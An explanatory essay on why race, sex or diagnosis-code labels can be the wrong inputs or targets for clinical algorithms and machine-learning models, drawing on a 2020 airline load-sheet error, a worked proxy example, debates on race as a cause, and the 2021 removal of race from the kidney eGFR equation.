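# When race, sex or a diagnosis code is the wrong variable for a clinical algorithm or AI model

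## How can a correct label be the wrong variable?

A clinical algorithm is a rule that turns facts about a patient into an estimate or a recommendation. Some are short formulas that a doctor could work out on paper, and others are machine-learning models, which derive their rules from the records of past patients. Many use a patient's race, sex or diagnosis codes. Hospitals collect these labels mainly to identify patients, bill for their care, count them and comply with the law. Doctors and researchers disagree about when such administrative categories belong in a calculation about the body. Machine learning has made the question more pressing, because developers can feed a model every column of a record without asking what each one measures.

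The same problem occurs outside medicine, as in an aviation case where nobody disputes the right answer. On 21 July 2020, a TUI Airways Boeing 737 left Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca with an error in its load sheet, which gives the pilots the aircraft's weight. The airline's system assigned each passenger a standard weight by category. FlightGlobal, a trade news site, reported that the programmers who upgraded the system during the pandemic shutdown worked in a country where "Miss" means a girl and "Ms" a grown woman. The software therefore recorded 38 British women who had checked in as "Miss" as children, at 35 kg each instead of 69 kg. According to the accident report, quoted in Travel Weekly's *“Serious incident” on flight sees female passengers classified as children*, the load sheet gave a weight 1,244 kg below the aircraft's actual mass.

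The flight was uneventful. The take-off speeds were one knot too low, but the engines happened to be giving slightly more thrust than the conditions required. The crew had noticed that the load sheet listed 65 children when they expected 29, but the captain found the number plausible because the pandemic had disrupted travel. Ground staff had found the same fault affecting three women eleven days earlier and had not filed a report.

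"Miss" was a correct form of address for all 38 women. The error came from a rule that inferred age from the title and weight from age. The rule would probably have worked in the programmers' own country. At TUI, staff, and then a program, changed the women's titles, and after the incident the airline added checks that adult women were listed as "Ms". These fixes changed a correct label so that the wrong rule would produce the right weight. That is reasonable when flights are leaving the next morning, but it doesn't correct the rule.

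### How the labels get into the record

The health-data standards body HL7 publishes a widely used template for exchanging patient records. *Resource Patient* lists the template's fields, which include name, birth date, address and marital status. The gender field accepts four values: male, female, other and unknown. The basic template has no field for race because racial categories vary too much between countries for systems to map them onto each other.

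In American hospitals, a patient states their race or a staff member guesses it, and someone picks the matching entry from a list derived from federal policy. The US government set standard categories in 1997 to help it enforce civil rights law by monitoring access to housing, schools and jobs for groups that had suffered discrimination, according to *Standardization and accuracy of race and ethnicity data* (Tsalidis, Bharadwaj and Shen, 2025). The Office of Management and Budget revised the standard in 2024 and has given agencies until March 2027 to submit their plans for the revision (Office of Management and Budget, 2026). The revised standard, *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (Office of Management and Budget, 2024), describes its categories as "socio-political constructs" and disclaims any attempt to define race biologically or genetically. A formula that treats race as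 a fact about kidneys or lungs therefore uses the categories in a way that the office responsible for them warns against.

A clerk usually records a patient's sex at registration, for administrative or legal purposes. *Gender harmony*, a 2021 paper on data standards, describes how systems then tend to pass that entry along with clinical data as though it were clinical data too.

Someone assigns a diagnosis code by reading the notes on a patient's care and translating them into the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a catalogue that the World Health Organization maintains. In the United States, certified coders do this after a hospital stay ends, and since 1983 the codes have determined what Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, pays for that stay, according to *A retrospective analysis using comorbidity detecting algorithmic software*. In Scandinavia, junior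 doctors commonly do the coding. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia* adds that hospitals there receive part of their funding based on the codes, which are also used to measure how much care a hospital provides and how good it is. A diagnosis code starts from a clinician's findings and looks more medical than a title or a race category, but choosing one is a decision about classification, and often about payment as well.

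### One field, three uses

Hospitals use the same field for at least three purposes, which need to be kept distinct. *Identity use* means finding and addressing the right person, as when a hospital compares name, birth date and gender to decide whether two records belong to one patient. *Clinical use* means calculating something about the body, such as a drug dose or a risk of stroke. *Audit use* means checking how an institution or a model treats different groups, for example whether a model misses more disease in Black patients than in white patients.

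An entry can serve one purpose well and another badly. HL7's documentation defined the gender field as administrative, meaning the gender that an institution attributes to a patient for record keeping. Yet the same page stated that the patient's gender "drives many clinical processes". Freida Hall pointed out the contradiction in a change request titled *Gender can't drive clinical processes if it's administrative*, and HL7 deleted the sentence. HL7 now advises against drawing any specific clinical meaning from the field unless sender and recipient have agreed on one beforehand.

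The deleted sentence was accurate about practice, though. The older documentation acknowledged that clinicians seldom record the facts about anatomy or chromosomes that a rule needs, so systems commonly use administrative gender instead. It recommended that software respond to a hysterectomy on a patient recorded as male with a warning that staff can override.

Deb, Lim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 821 tools on MDCalc, a website of medical calculators, in *Sex and gender classification in clinical decision-support tools*. They found 84 with a field for sex or gender, and all but one of these offer only "male" and "female". Of the 70 studies behind these tools that explicitly reported sex or gender, 55 took it from electronic health records, 13 got it from the patients themselves, and two did not specify the source. So a doctor who enters "female" is usually comparing the patient with people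 listed as female in a hospital's records years earlier, under whatever definition those records used.

*When algorithms infer gender* (Gronsbell, Thurston and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of 1.5 million adult patients at Mass General Brigham, a large American hospital system. Every patient's record included legal sex, but only 20% included gender identity or sex assigned at birth. Anyone building a model on those records will be strongly tempted to use legal sex because it is the only complete field of the three.

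Auditing differs from the other two uses because it can require a hospital to keep a label that no formula should use. As Tsalidis and colleagues note, developers may want race to test a finished model for worse performance in some group, whether or not the model takes race as an input. If a hospital deletes race from its records as well as from a formula, it can no longer check whether removing it from the formula helped.

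### Inputs, targets and stand-ins

Any predictive tool uses inputs to predict an outcome, called the target. The CHA2DS2-VASc score estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Sex is an input and stroke is the target. Deb and colleagues warn that if a clinic records sex differently from the study that produced the score, the patient may be put in the wrong risk group, which could change the decision about blood thinners. They expect transgender and non-binary patients to face most of the risk of such errors.

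A label can also be the wrong variable when it is the outcome a model is trained to predict, and this is easier to overlook. Suppose developers train a model to predict heart failure, and count past patients as having had it if their records contain the code. The model then learns to predict the code. If coders miss cases, or payment rules favour one code over another, the model will learn those patterns too. Its accuracy score will not reveal the problem, because the developers calculate it against the same codes.

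Most administrative inputs are proxies, variables that stand in for something harder to measure. A proxy works to the extent that it correlates with what it stands in for. In medicine, that is often a physiological variable, such as muscle mass, a hormone level, or the presence or absence of an organ. The best-known dispute is about a kidney function equation that adjusted its result by race, and muscle mass was one of the justifications for the adjustment.

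A proxy can be a reasonable choice. TUI's standard weight of 69 kg for women was a proxy. Few women weigh exactly that, but an airline needs only the total, and over a full cabin the heavier and lighter passengers roughly cancel out. Weighing everyone at the gate would be slow and unpopular, and would add little accuracy. Using one weight for every passenger would be less accurate on a flight full of families. Medicine has many similar cases, in which the direct measurement is expensive, invasive or unavailable when the patient arrives, and a rough estimate is better than none. But in medicine the errors mostly don't cancel out, because a dose goes to one person.

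It also matters whether a variable predicts an outcome or causes it. Changing a passenger's title from "Miss" to "Ms" raises the software's estimate of her weight from 35 to 69 kg, but her actual weight stays the same. Similarly, a model may correctly learn that patients with a certain diagnosis code tend to die sooner, but erasing the code would not help them live longer. A label can still be useful for forecasting if it and the outcome keep occurring together in the population where the forecast is used. The British passengers show how that can stop being true when a rule moves to a new country. Anyone who wants to change the outcome, or explain why two groups differ, needs to know about causes, which a good forecast does not reveal.

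### False labels and misused true ones

Records also contain mistakes, which are a different problem. In 2021 a British journalist named Thorp was offered a Covid vaccine unexpectedly early and rang the surgery to ask why. The London Economic reported that someone had entered a height of six foot two as 6.2 centimetres, which gave a body mass index of 28,000, when 40 counts as morbidly obese. The rule giving priority to people with a very high index worked as intended, but it was applied to a false number.

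Race fields contain many errors, most of them not obvious. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked 4,333 parents at three Michigan health systems to state their child's race and compared the answers with the medical record. The two matched exactly for 41% to 78% of children, depending on the system. When the researchers combined the answers into five or six broad groups, agreement rose to between 79% and 88%, so in the worst system about one child in five still had the wrong race on file or none at all. When the record listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97% of the time, but only 71% to 91% of the children whose parents identified them as Black were listed that way in the record. One system offered 6 racial categories, another 17 and the third 49, and Freed and colleagues concluded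 that a longer list leaves more room for error. They also mention that staff who feel awkward asking may enter their own assessment of the child's race.

Errors on this scale are serious when the data are used for audits. Freed and colleagues warn that studies using such data may have missed real disparities and reported some that do not exist. In principle, the remedy is to ask people directly, train staff and correct the entries.

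A label can be correct and still be the wrong variable for a calculation, in which case correcting the record doesn't help. One way to tell a wrong label from a wrong variable is to imagine that every entry has been confirmed by the person it describes, and then rerun the calculation. Thorp's body mass index would come out right, but the 38 women would still be counted as 35 kg each, since all of them would confirm that they go by "Miss". A formula that uses race as a proxy for muscle mass would also still be wrong for a slight Black patient or a muscular white one, however carefully the hospital asked about race. The two faults can occur together, as when a formula adjusts for race and a clerk has guessed the patient's race. Correcting the guess would still leave the formula using the wrong variable.

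Whether an entry counts as false can depend on how it is used. If a clerk records a patient's race by looking at them, the entry may misstate the patient's identity. But it may be better evidence than the patient's own answer for an auditor who suspects that staff treat people differently by appearance, because it records what the staff saw.

Anyone who runs a record system or builds a model on one has to decide when to keep a label, when to replace it with a measurement, and when to split it into several fields. TUI could do all three. It could keep "Miss" for greeting passengers, use age in the weight calculation, and store the two separately on the booking form. The choice is harder for hospitals, because the better variable may require a blood test or an awkward conversation, and a new field is useful only if people fill it in. Gronsbell and colleagues report that among nearly 400,000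 adult primary care patients in Ontario, 0.8% had their gender identity documented in their records.

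## Why does a category predict well on average and fail for individuals, and can it be a cause?

An example with invented numbers shows why a proxy that works well for a large group can fail for a single patient. Suppose a health outcome Y always equals twice a body measurement M. A hospital has two equally large groups of patients, A and B, and every patient's group is recorded correctly. M averages 10 in group A and 8 in group B. Its standard deviation is 2 in each group, so patients typically differ from their own group's average by about 2 units.

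Y therefore averages 20 in group A and 16 in group B, with a standard deviation of 4 in each. A model that has only the label does best by predicting 20 for everyone in A and 16 for everyone in B. These predictions are accurate for groups. The average Y of 100 patients from group A will almost always fall within one unit of 20, which is close enough for planning next year's budget.

The label is much weaker evidence about one patient. The variance of Y, its average squared distance from the mean, is the sum of a part between groups and a part within them. The mean for the whole hospital is 18 and each group's mean lies 2 away from it, so the part between groups is 2² = 4. The standard deviation within each group is 4, so the part within groups is 4² = 16. The label explains 4 out of 20, or a fifth of the variance, and the gap between the group means is no larger than the standard deviation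 within each group.

Guessing 18 for every patient gives a typical error of about 4.5, and using the label reduces that only to 4. If M follows a bell curve, about one in six patients in group B has a higher Y than group A's average. For roughly 40% of all patients, 18 is closer to the patient's actual Y than the label's prediction is.

Real labels cover wide variation too. Albert and Delano (2022), in *Sex Trouble*, point out that women before and after the menopause may both have an "F" in their records, although their oestrogen levels differ. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *History of Race-Based Clinical Algorithms and Their Impact on Achieving Health Equity* (2023), the emergency physician Jennifer Tsai cited studies that found more genetic difference within racial groups than between them. That finding doesn't by itself make race useless as a predictor. In the example,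 four fifths of the variance also lies within the groups, yet the label improves prediction slightly.

### Once someone measures M

A patient with an M of 9 has a Y of 18 in either group. The label helps predict Y only because it helps predict M, so once a doctor knows M, the label doesn't improve the prediction. A formula fitted to predict Y from both M and the label would multiply M by 2 and the label by zero.

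The case for keeping the label alongside a test is stronger when the test is noisy, because the label then adds more to the prediction. Suppose the test for M has a random error with a standard deviation of 2, equal to the standard deviation of true M within each group. The best estimate of a patient's M is then midway between the test reading and the group average. A reading of 9 gives a predicted Y of 19 in group A and 17 in group B, a difference of 2. Averaging four independent readings would halve the error's standard deviation and reduce that difference to 0.8.

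As with the passengers' titles, editing the record changes only the estimate. Changing a patient's recorded label from B to A raises the label-only prediction by 4, from 16 to 20, but does not change Y. A treatment that raised M by 2 would raise Y itself by 4. The edit could still affect the patient through a doctor's decision, for example if the doctor withheld a drug because of the new prediction.

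### A different hospital or a different decade

The label's small advantage also depends on the group averages staying the same. Suppose the developers fix the predictions at 20 and 16 and sell the model to two other hospitals, and Y equals 2M in all three hospitals.

| Hospital | Average M in group A | Average M in group B | Typical error using the label | Typical error guessing 18 for everyone |
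|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Second | 9 | 9 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Third | 8 | 10 | 5.7 | 4.5 |

The label does exactly as much harm in the second hospital as it did good in the original one. It does much more harm in the third, where the gap is reversed. Neither hospital has any mistakes in its records, and a formula that used M would have no error in any of the three hospitals.

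Averages can shift when a specialist clinic sees only patients with a low M, whichever group they belong to, or when one group's diet changes over a generation. The meaning of the label can also shift. Albert and Delano note that the meaning of a sex marker at a particular hospital may depend on the local rules for changing one's name, and may change when those rules do. Tsai told the National Academies workshop that the US census has changed its definitions of race at every count since 1790.

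A formula based on M can also become inaccurate if a laboratory adopts a method that reads 10% too high or if a new treatment changes the relation between M and Y. But a laboratory can check its method against a standard sample, whereas a hospital can discover that the relation between a label and M has changed only by measuring M or by waiting to see what happens to its patients.

### Can race be a cause?

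The example does not show why M differs between the groups. The reason might be diet, pollution, earlier medical care or inheritance. Researchers have long disagreed about whether race or sex can itself count as a cause.

In 1986 the statistician Paul Holland argued that only things that could, at least in principle, be treatments in an experiment can be causes. A hormone can be a cause because a doctor can give it to a patient or withhold it, and can ask how the same patient would have fared otherwise. Race, on Holland's view, is an attribute. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (Kohler-Hausmann, 2019) quotes his reasoning that an attribute can change only if the person changes too and is no longer the same unit of study. On this view, a statement that Y is 4 lower in group B reports an association, and it doesn't make sense to say that being in group B lowers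 Y by 4.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl rejected Holland's restriction. *Non-Manipulable Causes* (Lewis, 2026) summarises Pearl's 2018 paper as arguing that a modeller can define the effect of race without being able to change anyone's race. The modeller writes equations for how each variable depends on the others, sets the race variable to a chosen value, and works out what follows. This gives the question a definite meaning, but the answer is only as good as the equations. In the example, the modeller would need to know how group membership affects M, but the hospital's data contain only the averages. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement for a related reason: the conditions for inferring a cause from data often fail for race.

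Medical researchers mostly encounter this question when interpreting a coefficient, the amount by which a fitted formula's result changes when the label changes. For the same patients in the example, the coefficient is 4 if the formula includes only the label, 2 if it also includes the noisy test, and 0 if it includes M itself. So researchers can't interpret a race coefficient as the effect of race on the body without knowing what else the formula included.

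VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *Rejoinder*, defend a causal reading of such coefficients that doesn't require anyone to imagine altering a person's race. They ask how much of a gap would remain if something that can be changed, such as income or diet, had the same distribution in both groups. Suppose that childhood diet accounts for half the difference in M. Giving both groups the same diet would cut the gap in Y from 4 to 2, and 2 is also the coefficient on the label in a formula that adjusts for diet. This reading holds only if diet does affect M, which the regression can't establish on its own. VanderWeele and Robinson also stress that the coefficient's meaning depends on whether researchers adjust for socioeconomic status early in life or later. By adulthood, a person's income may already reflect how others have treated their group.

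*Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) considers the effect of a person's race as someone else perceives it, rather than the person's actual race. A researcher can't assign a race to a patient but can assign one to a fictional patient's file before a doctor reads it. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research*, a 2021 epidemiology commentary, reports that some researchers consider such experiments on clinicians well defined, while others still find the meaning of "discrimination" in them ambiguous. These experiments can show that doctors treat two groups differently, which makes them suitable for an audit, but they can't show anything about M.

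Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements, some of which researchers can vary. They propose two kinds of study, one that exposes people to a racial cue, such as a name, and one that measures the effect of an element that varies within one racial group. Wasow and Sen's (2025) lecture slides on the paper, *Race as a Bundle of Sticks*, cite research from Haiti, where most people identify as Black and skin tone explains more economic variation than racial category does. In Guatemala the category matters more. The slides present the approach as only a partial solution.

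In at least one medical case, a single trait associated with race caused the harm. During the Covid pandemic, researchers found that pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, were less likely to detect dangerously low levels in Black patients than in white ones. Dorothy Roberts, a professor of law and sociology, told the National Academies workshop that manufacturers had calibrated the devices on people with lighter skin. The relevant variable was skin colour, which varies within every racial category, so adjusting the device for race would still have produced wrong readings for a light-skinned Black patient and a dark-skinned white one.

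### The objection that there is no "all else" to hold equal

Kohler-Hausmann thinks the argument about whether race can be manipulated has missed the real problem, which is the assumption such experiments make about what race is. Researchers can get around the practical obstacle by changing the name on a job application, much as the comedian Eddie Murphy put on white make-up in a 1984 television sketch to find out how New Yorkers treat a white man.

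Kohler-Hausmann defends a constructivist theory of race, in which slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation created the racial categories that Americans now take for granted. If that is right, a person's neighbourhood and schooling are part of what race is, not a neutral background against which it acts. A study that holds them equal reduces race to outward signs, such as skin colour, and measures the effect of those signs.

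*Which Effect of Race?* (Leavitt, 2026) discusses at length an example from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, in which a prosecutor reads the files of a Black and a white suspect and decides whether to bring charges. Both were arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. A Black suspect is "expected" there and a white one "unexpected", so the same address may not mean the same thing to the prosecutor in both files.

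*The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) applies this objection to machine learning, where methods such as counterfactual fairness compare a model's decision about a person with the decision it would have made if that person were of another race. Developers have to define what race is before they can change someone's race in a model, and a database column that records race doesn't define it.

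The objection applies to the worked example if a low M is part of what it means to be in group B, as poor nutrition might be for a group that others have kept poor. An A patient and a B patient who both have an M of 9 can still be compared, but neither is typical, because 9 is low for group A and high for group B.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, reply that a category can be a cause even if nobody can change it without changing its parts. They describe a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. It pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. Red is a coarser description that covers both crimson and scarlet, and it works as a cause because the bird responds to the two shades in the same way. Race might be a cause in the same way, as a coarse description of the social and natural features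 that make it up. Modellers would have to say which features those are, and others could then dispute the choice.

This reply allows race to be a cause, but it also suggests why labels do badly in clinical formulas. Coarse descriptions work when the differences they ignore don't affect the outcome. Here, Y responds to every difference in M, and M ranges from about 6 to about 14 among patients in group A. Even if M were part of what defines the group, the label would be a poor summary of M for anyone setting a dose.

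Leavitt's reply is more radical because it rejects an assumption that Sen and Wasow share with their critics, that a causal effect of race requires holding all else equal. Leavitt argues that researchers may also compare people whose other traits differ as they typically do between the groups, and that the result is just as much a causal effect. Both kinds of comparison concern effects on a decision-maker who encounters the two people. Suppose a doctor sets a dose, Y, at twice M. An A patient and a B patient with the same M get the same dose, so the effect is 0. An average A patient and an average B patient get doses that differ by 4, so the effect in that comparison is 4.

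A finding can change depending on whether other traits are held equal or allowed to vary with the category. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour a Hispanic candidate. In the same data, the preference was indistinguishable from zero when all else was equal, but clear when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity.

This seems to be the best answer to the claim that causal methods can't handle a socially constructed category, but it doesn't settle Kohler-Hausmann's main question, which is whether the difference amounts to discrimination. The doctor in the example ignores the label. The difference of 4 may be what the patients need, or it may pass on the results of years of poor care. The number is the same in either case, so answering the question requires a view about what is fair, as Kohler-Hausmann argues.

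Leavitt's argument also needs a criterion for group membership that doesn't rely on any of the traits that go with membership. For race, Leavitt uses actual or presumed descent. Descent doesn't determine who counts as female, so extending the argument to sex requires another criterion.

### Which meaning of "sex"?

Richardson (2022) argues in *Sex Contextualism* that the research context determines what "sex" means, how many categories it has, and whether it is relevant at all, so biomedical researchers shouldn't look for one criterion for sex that fits every study. Richardson compares sex with age. Everyone has a fixed year of birth, but a 72-year-old heart may have a biological age of 40, and researchers choose the measure of age that suits their question.

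In an experiment on wound infections, researchers at the University of Alabama found that female mice resisted sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, without any treatment. When they repeated the experiment, all the untreated females succumbed. By chance, the mice in the first experiment had been at the oestrogen peak of their reproductive cycle, while those in the second were at a low point. The team later proposed oestrogen injections for wounded soldiers, including men.

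Here oestrogen is M and the sex label is the proxy. Although the label was correct for every mouse, comparing all the males with all the females would have hidden the finding. Richardson counts at least four groups that matter for this treatment: males, postmenopausal females, and females at each of the two stages of the cycle.

For some cell lines, the label "male" or "female" means almost nothing. Scientists grew the HeLa cell line from a woman's tumour in 1951 and have since used it to study prostate cancer. One analysis of cell lines from men found that at least 40% had lost their Y chromosome. Since 2016 the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, has nevertheless required the scientists it funds to plan for comparing male and female cells, tissues and animals. Richardson accepts that sex is a real pathway of development with many biological consequences,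 and that comparing males and females is sometimes the right design, but objects to treating it as the right design everywhere.

Philosophers disagree about whether biology needs a single basic definition of sex. Paul Griffiths holds that the basic definition comes from evolutionary biology: females make large reproductive cells and males make small ones. He thinks all medical definitions depend on it. Watkins and DiMarco (2025) reply in *Sex eliminativism* that this definition is of little use to a biologist who explains behaviour by hormone levels. They would drop "biological sex" from much of biology and name the specific trait each time. The disagreement matters less for drug dosing, because doses aren't based on the size of a patient's reproductive cells. Even someone who accepts Griffiths's definition has to say which hormone, organ or body size the dosing formula depends on.

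Richardson wrote about laboratories, where researchers can decide what to measure, but people who train models on hospital records have to use what clerks and clinicians entered years ago. Albert and Delano note that a field called "sex" may hold the sex assigned at birth, the sex or gender used for administration, or the patient's gender identity. They found no machine-learning study of health records that discussed how the hospital had gathered its sex data or what the entries meant.

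### What holds whichever view is right

Many practical decisions don't depend on settling the dispute over causes. If a formula is meant to estimate Y, and a doctor can get a reliable M at a reasonable cost, M is the better input. If M is unavailable or the test is poor, the decision to keep the label should depend on whether it reduces errors among the patients the hospital now treats. Developers who keep it should still be able to say what it stands for. Darshali Vyas, a physician at Massachusetts General Hospital, told the National Academies workshop that a pattern in the data doesn't justify a race adjustment until someone has worked out what race represents in that setting.

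A flip test, which changes the label in a record and reruns the model, is a proper experiment even by Holland's strict standard, because the thing under study is the software and anyone can edit its input. In the example, the flip test gives 4 for the label-only model and 0 for the formula that uses M. These numbers measure how much each one relies on the label, not the effect of group membership on anyone's body. To change that body, a doctor would have to act on M or on whatever lowers it.

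The theory does matter for audits, because an auditor has to choose whom to compare. Suppose an auditor asks whether a hospital that doses by M treats group B fairly. Comparing patients with the same M gives a difference of zero, while comparing the average patient in each group gives a difference of 4. Leavitt suggests that researchers either report several comparisons or choose one and defend it. Reporting both seems wiser for a hospital, because readers who saw only the zero might not think to ask why M is lower in group B.

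## What happened when race was removed from the kidney function equation?

The kidney equation is the best-documented race adjustment in medicine, because researchers can check its results against direct measurements and follow what happened to patients after it changed. The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute. To measure it, staff inject a substance such as iohexol and track how fast the kidneys remove it. This is slow and costly, so doctors usually calculate an estimate, the eGFR, from the creatinine level in a blood sample. The eGFR is given in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size.

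Creatinine is a waste product of muscle. When the kidneys filter less, it builds up in the blood, so a high level suggests poor kidney function. But a muscular person also produces more of it than a slight person whose kidneys work equally well. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) lists several other influences, including a high-protein diet and the antibiotic trimethoprim, both of which can raise creatinine without any change in filtration. An equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine has to allow for such differences, and its developers used age, sex and race to do so.

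### How race entered the formula

The race term dates from 1999, when researchers built an equation from a trial called Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD). They had direct GFR measurements for 1,628 people with kidney disease, fitted the equation to 1,070 of them and tested it on the other 558. Among patients with the same creatinine, age and sex, those recorded as Black had a higher measured GFR, so the equation multiplied their results by a constant, about 1.21 in the version recalibrated in 2006. Mohottige and colleagues recount that study staff had assigned each patient's race by skin colour. The analysis counted 87 Hispanic and 17 Asian patients as white. To explain the difference in GFR, the MDRD team cited earlier studies in which Black people had more muscle on average. Mohottige and colleagues consider those studies weak because many used convenience samples and unvalidated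 ways of measuring muscle.

In 2009 the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI) pooled ten studies with more than 8,000 participants and produced a more accurate equation. Black participants' measured GFR was on average 15.9% higher than that of others with the same creatinine, age and sex, so the new factor was 1.159. As *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* points out in defending the factor, it assumes only that Black people have more creatinine in their blood on average, not that they have healthier kidneys.

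With the coefficients rounded as in *Association between Kidney Function and Framingham Global Cardiovascular Disease Risk Score*, and the race term included, the 2009 equation is:

eGFR = 141 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.018 [if female] × 1.159 [if Black]

Scr is the creatinine level in milligrams per decilitre. For men κ is 0.9 and α is −0.411, and for women κ is 0.7 and α is −0.329, so the formula also relies on a sex label. "Min" and "max" mean the smaller and the larger of the two numbers in the brackets, so the first power affects the result only when creatinine is below κ, and the second only when it is above.

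For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7, dividing the creatinine by 0.9 gives 4.11, and raising that to the power −1.209 gives 0.181. The age term, 0.993 to the power 50, is 0.704. Multiplying 141 by 0.181 and 0.704 gives an eGFR of 18.0. If he is recorded as Black, the last factor raises it to 20.8.

In the United States, kidney patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant only when their eGFR is 20 or less. Waiting time largely decides who gets the next kidney from a deceased donor. Under the 2009 equation, a 50-year-old man qualified at a creatinine of about 3.4 if doctors counted him as non-Black and about 3.8 if they counted him as Black. A creatinine that gave a non-Black man an eGFR of 20 gave a Black man of the same age an eGFR of 23.2. If the Black man's eGFR then fell by 2 a year, he would qualify about 19 months after the non-Black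 man.

*Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient for Race* (Zelnick, Leca and colleagues, 2021) found such a delay among 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease, who reached the threshold sooner when the researchers left out the race term. It also found that the common estimates, with or without the race term, matched directly measured kidney function poorly.

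### Was it muscle?

If muscle explains the race term, a formula that includes muscle shouldn't need that term. Hsu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Race, Genetic Ancestry, and Estimating Kidney Function in CKD*, using data from 1,248 people with chronic kidney disease whose GFR they had measured directly. At the same creatinine, age and sex, Black participants had a 12.8% higher measured GFR. The researchers then added measures of body build and 24-hour urinary creatinine to the formula. The best combination reduced the difference to 8.7%, accounting for about a third of it.

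That may understate the role of muscle. The team estimated lean tissue indirectly, by passing a weak electric current through the body, and a label keeps some of its weight in a formula when the measurement beside it is noisy. A British paper, *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity in the United Kingdom*, cites another analysis of the same American cohort in which adjusting for body composition reduced the race effect much further, from 20% to 3.3%. The effect did not disappear in either analysis.

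Defenders of the race term have survey evidence too. *Retaining Race* cites a national survey in which Black Americans averaged 11% more muscle mass than white Americans, close to the size of the adjustment. Genes may also contribute. *African ancestry-enriched variants in the GATM gene are associated with elevated serum creatinine levels* reports that some variants of a gene involved in making creatine, the source of creatinine, are more common in people with African ancestry and are associated with higher creatinine.

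When Hsu and colleagues replaced race with the percentage of a person's African ancestry, the formula did about as well. They caution that race and ancestry were so closely correlated in their sample that social conditions could still explain the association.

The adjustment also worked badly abroad. Mohottige and colleagues report large errors in South Africa and Ghana, and overestimates in two groups of people of African descent living in Europe. Most plausibly, the Black Americans in these studies did have more creatinine at a given level of kidney function, for several reasons including muscle, but those reasons don't apply equally to everyone recorded as Black.

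### The 2021 revision

In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the race term. It had two simple ways to remove race. Laboratories could delete the factor of 1.159 and give everyone the result previously reserved for non-Black patients, as some hospitals had already done. Or statisticians could fit the whole equation again to the 2009 data without telling it anyone's race, which changes the other coefficients too. On 23 September 2021, as the National Kidney Foundation's *NKF and ASN Release New Way to Diagnose Kidney Diseases* (2021) announced, the task force chose the refitted equation. *Role of Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate in Clinical Research* prints it:

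eGFR = 142 × min(Scr/κ, 1)^α × max(Scr/κ, 1)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age × 1.012 [if female]

Here κ is unchanged, and α is −0.302 for men and −0.241 for women. The 50-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.7 now has an eGFR of 19.1 whatever his race, so he qualifies for the waiting list.

The task force's report, *A Unifying Approach for GFR Estimation*, recommends the equation because it omits race, was developed in a diverse population, could be adopted immediately by every laboratory, and has possible harms that do not fall disproportionately on any one group. The claim about harms is best judged against direct measurements of kidney function. The equation's developers tested several formulas on 4,050 people from other studies, 579 of them Black.

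| Formula | Median error, Black participants | Median error, others | Within 30% of measured GFR, Black participants | Within 30%, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 creatinine, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| 2009 creatinine, race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 86.4% | 89.5% |
| 2021 creatinine, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 87.2% | 86.5% |
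| Cystatin C alone | 0.1 too high | 0.7 too low | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 2021 creatinine and cystatin C | 0.1 too low | 2.9 too high | 90.5% | 90.8% |

Deleting the race term would have put nearly all the new error on Black patients. Refitting the equation without race spread the error across both groups, but the gap between the groups' errors is 7.6 with either method, compared with 3.2 for the old equation. The split depends on who was in the original data, where about 31% of participants were Black. If that share had been larger, the error would have been smaller for Black patients and larger for everyone else.

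### Does removing race cost accuracy?

Hsu and colleagues argued against removing race from creatinine-based equations. Their formula's estimates fell within 10% of measured GFR for 42% of Black participants when it included race and for 31% when it did not. The share within 30% was 86% either way.

Their results also count against the common claim that the old equation overestimated kidney function in Black patients as a group. *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), for example, reports that it made their kidneys "appear healthier than they really were". In the developers' test, the equation did overestimate GFR by 3.7 units for the typical Black participant, but the error vanished when the developers allowed for differences in how the studies had measured GFR. In Hsu's patients, a formula with race was close to correct on average. So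 the case for removing race can't rest on the claim that the adjustment was wrong for Black Americans as a group. The case is stronger when based on the individual patients whom the adjustment misjudged, and on the consequences of a mistake for people who already have a high rate of kidney failure.

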